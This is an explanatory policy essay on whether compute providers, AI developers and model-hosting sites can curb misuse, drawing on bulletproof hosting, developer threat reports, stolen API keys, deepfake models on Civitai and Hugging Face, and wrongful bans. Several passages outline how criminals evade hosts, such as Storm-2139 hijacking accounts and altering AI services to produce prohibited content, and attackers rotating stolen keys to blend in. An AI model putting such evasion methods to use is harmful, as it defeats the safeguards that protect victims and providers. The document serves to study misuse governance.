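Notices and quarantine rely on infected subscribers having little reason to resist a cleanup. These subscribers are victims of the criminal too, and they didn't choose their ISP because it was lax. Someone who rents hardware to do harm already knows how it is being used, so a notice only warns them that the provider is watching, and they can look for another provider that doesn't.

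Van Eeten and colleagues warned in 2010 about hosts that shelter criminals. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that knowingly lets criminals use its servers and helps them stay online. The Delft group later analysed seven years of MaxiDed's records in *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019).

MaxiDed's customers chose it because it tolerated abuse. It advertised openly on the web, and its listings showed which of twelve activities each server allowed, from pirated films to the forged addresses used in traffic floods. When one of the researchers asked in a live chat for a server to host malware, spam and botnet controls, the operator said MaxiDed left those uses off its public list and sent links to suitable servers. Permission for abuse was also cheap, with the median physical server costing $95 a month without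 it and $146 with it.

MaxiDed had no network of its own, and merchants used its site to resell servers from 394 legitimate hosting companies. Fifteen of these companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but they were a weak control point because the merchants could switch to hundreds of others. Supply was also plentiful, since customers bought only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer.

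The hosting companies did shut some servers down early, but never more than 23 percent in any risk category. Customers coped by treating servers as disposable. Those with the riskiest uses typically paid for a month at a time and lost a median of six days' rent when a host cut them off.

MaxiDed also shows a weakness in identity checks. Noroozian and colleagues looked up a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts in the public records of who holds which internet addresses. For 76 percent of the servers, the records listed no reseller. A host that checked its customer's passport might therefore have checked the reseller's, without learning who was using the server. Know-your-customer rules would have to cover resellers and the people behind them, as bank rules often do.

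MaxiDed sold ordinary servers. AI chips are scarcer and more expensive, so they may not be oversupplied as its servers were. Its customers' tactics would fail for a large training run, because current methods need thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them. But those tactics would work for someone running a finished model on a few rented chips, who could lose the account and start again elsewhere the same day.

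MaxiDed was also less profitable than its reputation suggested, making about $280,000 in seven years before paying for staff and offices. Noroozian and colleagues think even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Identity checks that a determined criminal could evade might therefore still help, if evading them raised costs enough for resellers like MaxiDed.

### Who would bear the cost

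Infected customers cost ISPs money, whereas a customer training a dangerous model may be one of a compute provider's best customers. The provider can lose tens of millions of dollars in revenue by refusing such a job. Any harm from the model falls on other people, perhaps long after the rental has ended.

Compute providers also face no obvious equivalent of blacklisting, which depends on tracing abuse to an address. A fraudulent email written on rented chips may reach the victim through a different company, so nobody knows which compute provider to punish. Blacklists can still include servers that send attacks directly, although they caught only a small fraction of the abuse at MaxiDed.

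Compute providers already bear some of the costs of misuse. They look for payment fraud because they lose money on unpaid bills, and a scandal could drive away other customers. Amazon's and Google's terms ban harmful uses of their clouds. Pressure to do more would have to come from regulation. Heim and colleagues suggest making operating licences, or access to the newest chips, depend on compliance. Losing access to chips would be the closest equivalent to an ISP being blacklisted. It would threaten the provider's whole business and harm innocent customers, so a regulator would have to reserve it for providers that persistently sheltered abusers.

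Charging compute providers for harm is easier to justify than charging ISPs was. Van Eeten and Bauer's objection to a pollution-style charge is weaker here because a compute provider earns rent from the harmful work itself. But a charge is fair only if there is proof of whose machines did the work and the provider had some way of knowing about the harm. Both are plausible for a huge training run. For a few hours of inference, the provider may have had no warning, and a heavy charge could lead it to turn away small or unfamiliar customers.

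### Privacy and the US Constitution

Watching customers more closely would also bring legal problems. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. It doesn't normally apply to private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can count as the government's agent. Lu argues that compute providers could become government agents in this sense if the law forced them to inspect training data they would otherwise leave alone.

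Lu expects courts to treat billing and usage logs like the numbers a person dials, which the Supreme Court has held are not protected because the phone company records them for its own business. Data that a customer has encrypted probably has more protection, though the Court has never ruled on this. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no right to privacy, since it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language.

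Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. The government can probably require providers to report the date and size of a training run, because these are facts. Judging whether a model could assist a cyberattack is closer to an opinion, and the provider may not have the information to form one. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. This is less certain, because courts protect code that expresses ideas but not necessarily code that performs a function. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a phone, but the FBI unlocked it another way before the courts settled the question.

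These objections have little force against the main proposal of Heim and colleagues, who rely on usage data and explicitly reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data. The objections are stronger against any attempt to find out what a model is for, which is the information that would help most against misuse.

Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" can narrow this gap. The chip runs the computation in a sealed area that even the provider cannot read, and can certify facts about that computation. A developer could prove that it had run a required safety test without revealing the model. In 2024 nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use. The methods also need the customer's cooperation. A regulator could demand proof from the few developers above a compute threshold, but the same technology would hide the work of small customers who had not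 been asked for proof.

### Rules for cloud customers

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks were based on an executive order from the end of the first Trump administration, and the training reports on Biden's Executive Order 14110.

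President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. That removed the basis for the training reports but left in place the older order behind the identity checks. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025.

Even if fully implemented, the rule would have left large gaps. It did not cover American customers, although Heim and colleagues point out that dangerous models could come from them too. As Lu reads it, the rule also required providers to report only the training runs they knew about. This would have helped providers avoid becoming agents of the government, but it would also have given them a reason not to look for other runs, much as legal worries discouraged some ISPs from looking for infected machines in 2007.

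A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further by banning US support for the remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because Chinese firms could rent elsewhere or build their own capacity, and US providers could then no longer see what they were doing. Their own scheme has a milder version of this problem, since customers who dislike identity checks can also rent abroad. They therefore wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, and Heim and colleagues later suggested that the United States and its allies could supply advanced chips only to countries that did.

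## Can the firms and sites that host AI models stop misuse?

A firm that runs an AI model itself can tell what the model is doing, which a compute provider normally can't do for a customer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic run the models behind ChatGPT and Claude for users over the internet, and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service also run models this way. Each request passes through the firm's systems, so the firm can check it, refuse it or suspend the account, much as an ISP can quarantine a customer. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai also host models, but mainly as files for download. Once someone has downloaded a file, the site can't take it back or see how they use it.

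### What developers catch

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, probably based in China's Hunan province, used Claude to look for flaws in security products and targeted about fifty organisations. At least two of its members were undergraduates. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic usually banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies.

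These firms can often see what a user intends, which an ISP or compute provider rarely can. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers pasted their messages to victims into ChatGPT and had it write status reports on each victim. A few asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", though more careful criminals would reveal less.

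Some investigations start with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such a tip works like an abuse notification, but it is harder to send to the right firm because a scam message doesn't show which company's model wrote it.

### How much goes unseen

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). The rise could mean more misuse, better detection or more users. The totals include people banned for using Claude from unsupported countries. Detailed information covers far fewer accounts. In a study of malicious cyber activity, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned over a year, chosen because it knew enough about what their users had done. The cases in its September 2026 report are fewer still, and Anthropic says they "aren't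 typical misuse".

Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of misuse the firms catch. ISPs probably heard about only a fraction of infections too, but researchers could use spam traps to compare ISPs from outside. A harmful request goes only to the firm running the model, so if the firm's tools miss it, there may be no other record of it.

A single firm may also see only part of an operation. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI only learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without the model because the user came back and asked it to edit status reports.

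Images are easier to study from outside, because detection software can estimate which model made them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people from an anonymous forum. The Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models accounted for over 42 percent of the images, and another open model, Wan, for about two-thirds of the videos. A firm that only runs its own models would not have seen the requests that produced these images and videos.

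That forum may not be typical, and people can also use hosted models to cause this kind of harm on a huge scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok, a model hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated three million sexualised images in 11 days. A firm's ability to see its users' requests helps only if the firm also blocks the harmful ones.

### Customers whose access criminals steal

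Most of the users described so far chose to break the rules, unlike the owner of an infected computer, but account holders can also be victims. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members of a criminal network it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' login credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service. They then altered what the services could do and resold access to buyers, who made prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities.

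Microsoft discovered the activity in July 2024 and revoked the unauthorised access, according to the security news site teiss. In December it sued ten unidentified people, and a court allowed it to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft considers this evidence of deterrence, but it gave no figures for abuse before and after the seizure.

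The trade in stolen access continued. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals collecting API keys, which are codes that let software use a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the attack look like the owner's work. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, switching between keys to blend in with the owners' traffic.

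The host can cancel a stolen key and warn its owner. The owner has more reason to respond than someone whose computer is sending spam, because the attacker's usage appears on the owner's bill. But a new key may not solve the problem if the owner's computer is infected, so the owner has to clean the computer as well. Anthropic found malware that stayed on victims' computers and sent criminals the new login details after a reset, much as a vulnerable camera can be reinfected with Mirai after a restart.

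### Vetting customers before they get access

A host can also limit who gets its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations, which apply through one verification programme for cybersecurity or another for the life sciences.

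This goes further than know-your-customer rules for rented hardware, because a model host can compare a customer's stated purpose with its requests. This comparison requires keeping records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic required all traffic for an earlier version of the two models to be retained for 30 days. Such retention is a real drawback for customers with confidential work.

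Vetting also makes approved customers a target. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole keys from at least one company but never got the model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers. This is encouraging, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if its detection had failed.

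### Sites that distribute model files

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, thought Hugging Face could become an influential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many companies and researchers publish their models there. But they found models harder to moderate than posts or videos. A model may be able to reproduce illegal material from training data that the site often cannot see, and the harm it does depends on how people use it.

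In 2022, a researcher trained a text model on posts from a forum known for hate speech and had it post there over 30,000 times. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case at the time. The site's chief executive first offered to keep the model available with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to run, but staff eventually blocked access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect toxic speech. Gorwa and Veale found that the main laws on online platforms and on AI left sites that host models without clear guidance.

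The purpose of an image model is often more obvious, because uploaders name it after the person it depicts. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads between them. Of about 2,000 models of real people that they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women. Downloads do not measure abuse, since one person may never use a model and another may make thousands of images with it.

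A few uploaders were especially active. About half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model shared only one, while one user shared 975. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest banning prolific uploaders as well as deleting models. These measures were harder to justify under Civitai's rules, which prohibited sexual depictions of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them. An uploader could comply by advertising a model with harmless pictures.

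### Payment companies as enforcers

In May 2025, Civitai lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users could not buy the site's currency or start new memberships. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The update called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said Civitai had to finish it within the week. Civitai also cited new US and European rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the timing suggests that payment companies were the more immediate cause.

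The payment companies' pressure on Civitai resembles blacklisting. Private companies threatened the site's whole business without a court order, and innocent users lost out too. The pressure also worked quickly, although Civitai had hosted such models since 2022. However, a provider can often get off a blacklist by stopping the abuse. The payment companies did not want to be associated with the content at all, so Civitai removed even harmless depictions. Payment companies also cannot pressure a site that takes no payments, such as the peer-to-peer system in Gorwa and Veale's survey, which has no known home country.

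Civitai's users soon began moving the models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and a separate website indexed them. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so perhaps a tenth were available again. Hugging Face could compare uploads with the digital fingerprints of the deleted files, but changing a file slightly gives it a new fingerprint.

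Cui and colleagues (2026) also found that deleted models remained available. Hugging Face and Civitai were the source of 99.6 percent of the models shared on the forum they studied, and 63 percent of the models had been deleted there at least once but could still be downloaded. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) add in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that Civitai's ban could not affect copies that people had already saved or shared privately. Deleting a model therefore mainly makes it harder for newcomers to find.

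### The five conditions applied to model hosts

The table applies the five conditions suggested by the botnet studies to both kinds of host.

| Condition | Firms that run models | Sites that distribute model files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse is concentrated in a few providers | Few firms run the strongest models, but nobody knows where most misuse happens | Two sites supplied nearly all the models on the forum studied |
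| The law or other firms can reach them | Mostly yes | Large sites yes, peer-to-peer systems hardly |
| They can see and stop the abuse | They see requests and can refuse them, though a harmful request may look ordinary | They can inspect and delete a file, but cannot see its use |
| They bear enough of the cost | Partly, through bad publicity and disputes over stolen access | Little, unless payment companies or regulators intervene |
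| Abusers cannot easily move elsewhere | Only if the alternatives are less capable | No, because people keep and share copies |

### What open-weight models leave for hosts to do

Open-weight models matter most for the last condition, since an abuser can use them without a host that monitors requests. At the end of 2026, the best open models were some months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, restricting a new capability at the host delays its spread but doesn't prevent it. A delay is useful if software makers can fix flaws in the meantime. It helps much less against sexual images of real people, which open models can already make.

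Misusers' choices suggest that hosted models still have advantages over models run locally. The Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's February report relied on local models, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other groups, likely based in China, that hid their location to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer there. OpenAI could not say why they preferred it. Criminals also take risks to steal access to Claude, though free computing and the cover of someone else's account may attract them as much as the model's quality.

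Open distribution has benefits that a host cannot easily match. People can adapt a model to their own work, study it, and run it without sending their data to anyone. They also keep it if a company or government later decides to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took two weeks to restore global access to Fable (Fortune, 2026). A government could not have withdrawn a downloaded model this way, which helps law-abiding users but is a problem if the model turns out to be dangerous.

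Most sharing of open models may also have little to do with abuse. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 7.3 percent depicted identifiable people, compared with 29 percent for Flux, a newer family of image models. These figures support removing particular models more than restricting open distribution altogether, although copying makes removal less effective.

### Blocking the wrong people

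Stricter hosts will also block more legitimate users. A security researcher testing a company's defences may ask much the same questions as someone planning to attack it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed about 52,000 of those bans, and Anthropic overturned 1,700, or 3.3 percent of appeals and about 0.1 percent of bans. The true error rate could be higher, because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed and Anthropic judged the appeals itself. Many bans may also have hit throwaway accounts, whose owners had no reason to appeal.

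A host can reduce the harm from mistakes by restricting a single request instead of the whole account. Forrester reports that Fable 5 could pass blocked questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. A user who is wrongly blocked keeps some of the service, like a customer in an ISP's walled garden, but a researcher who needs the stronger model still has to apply for it.
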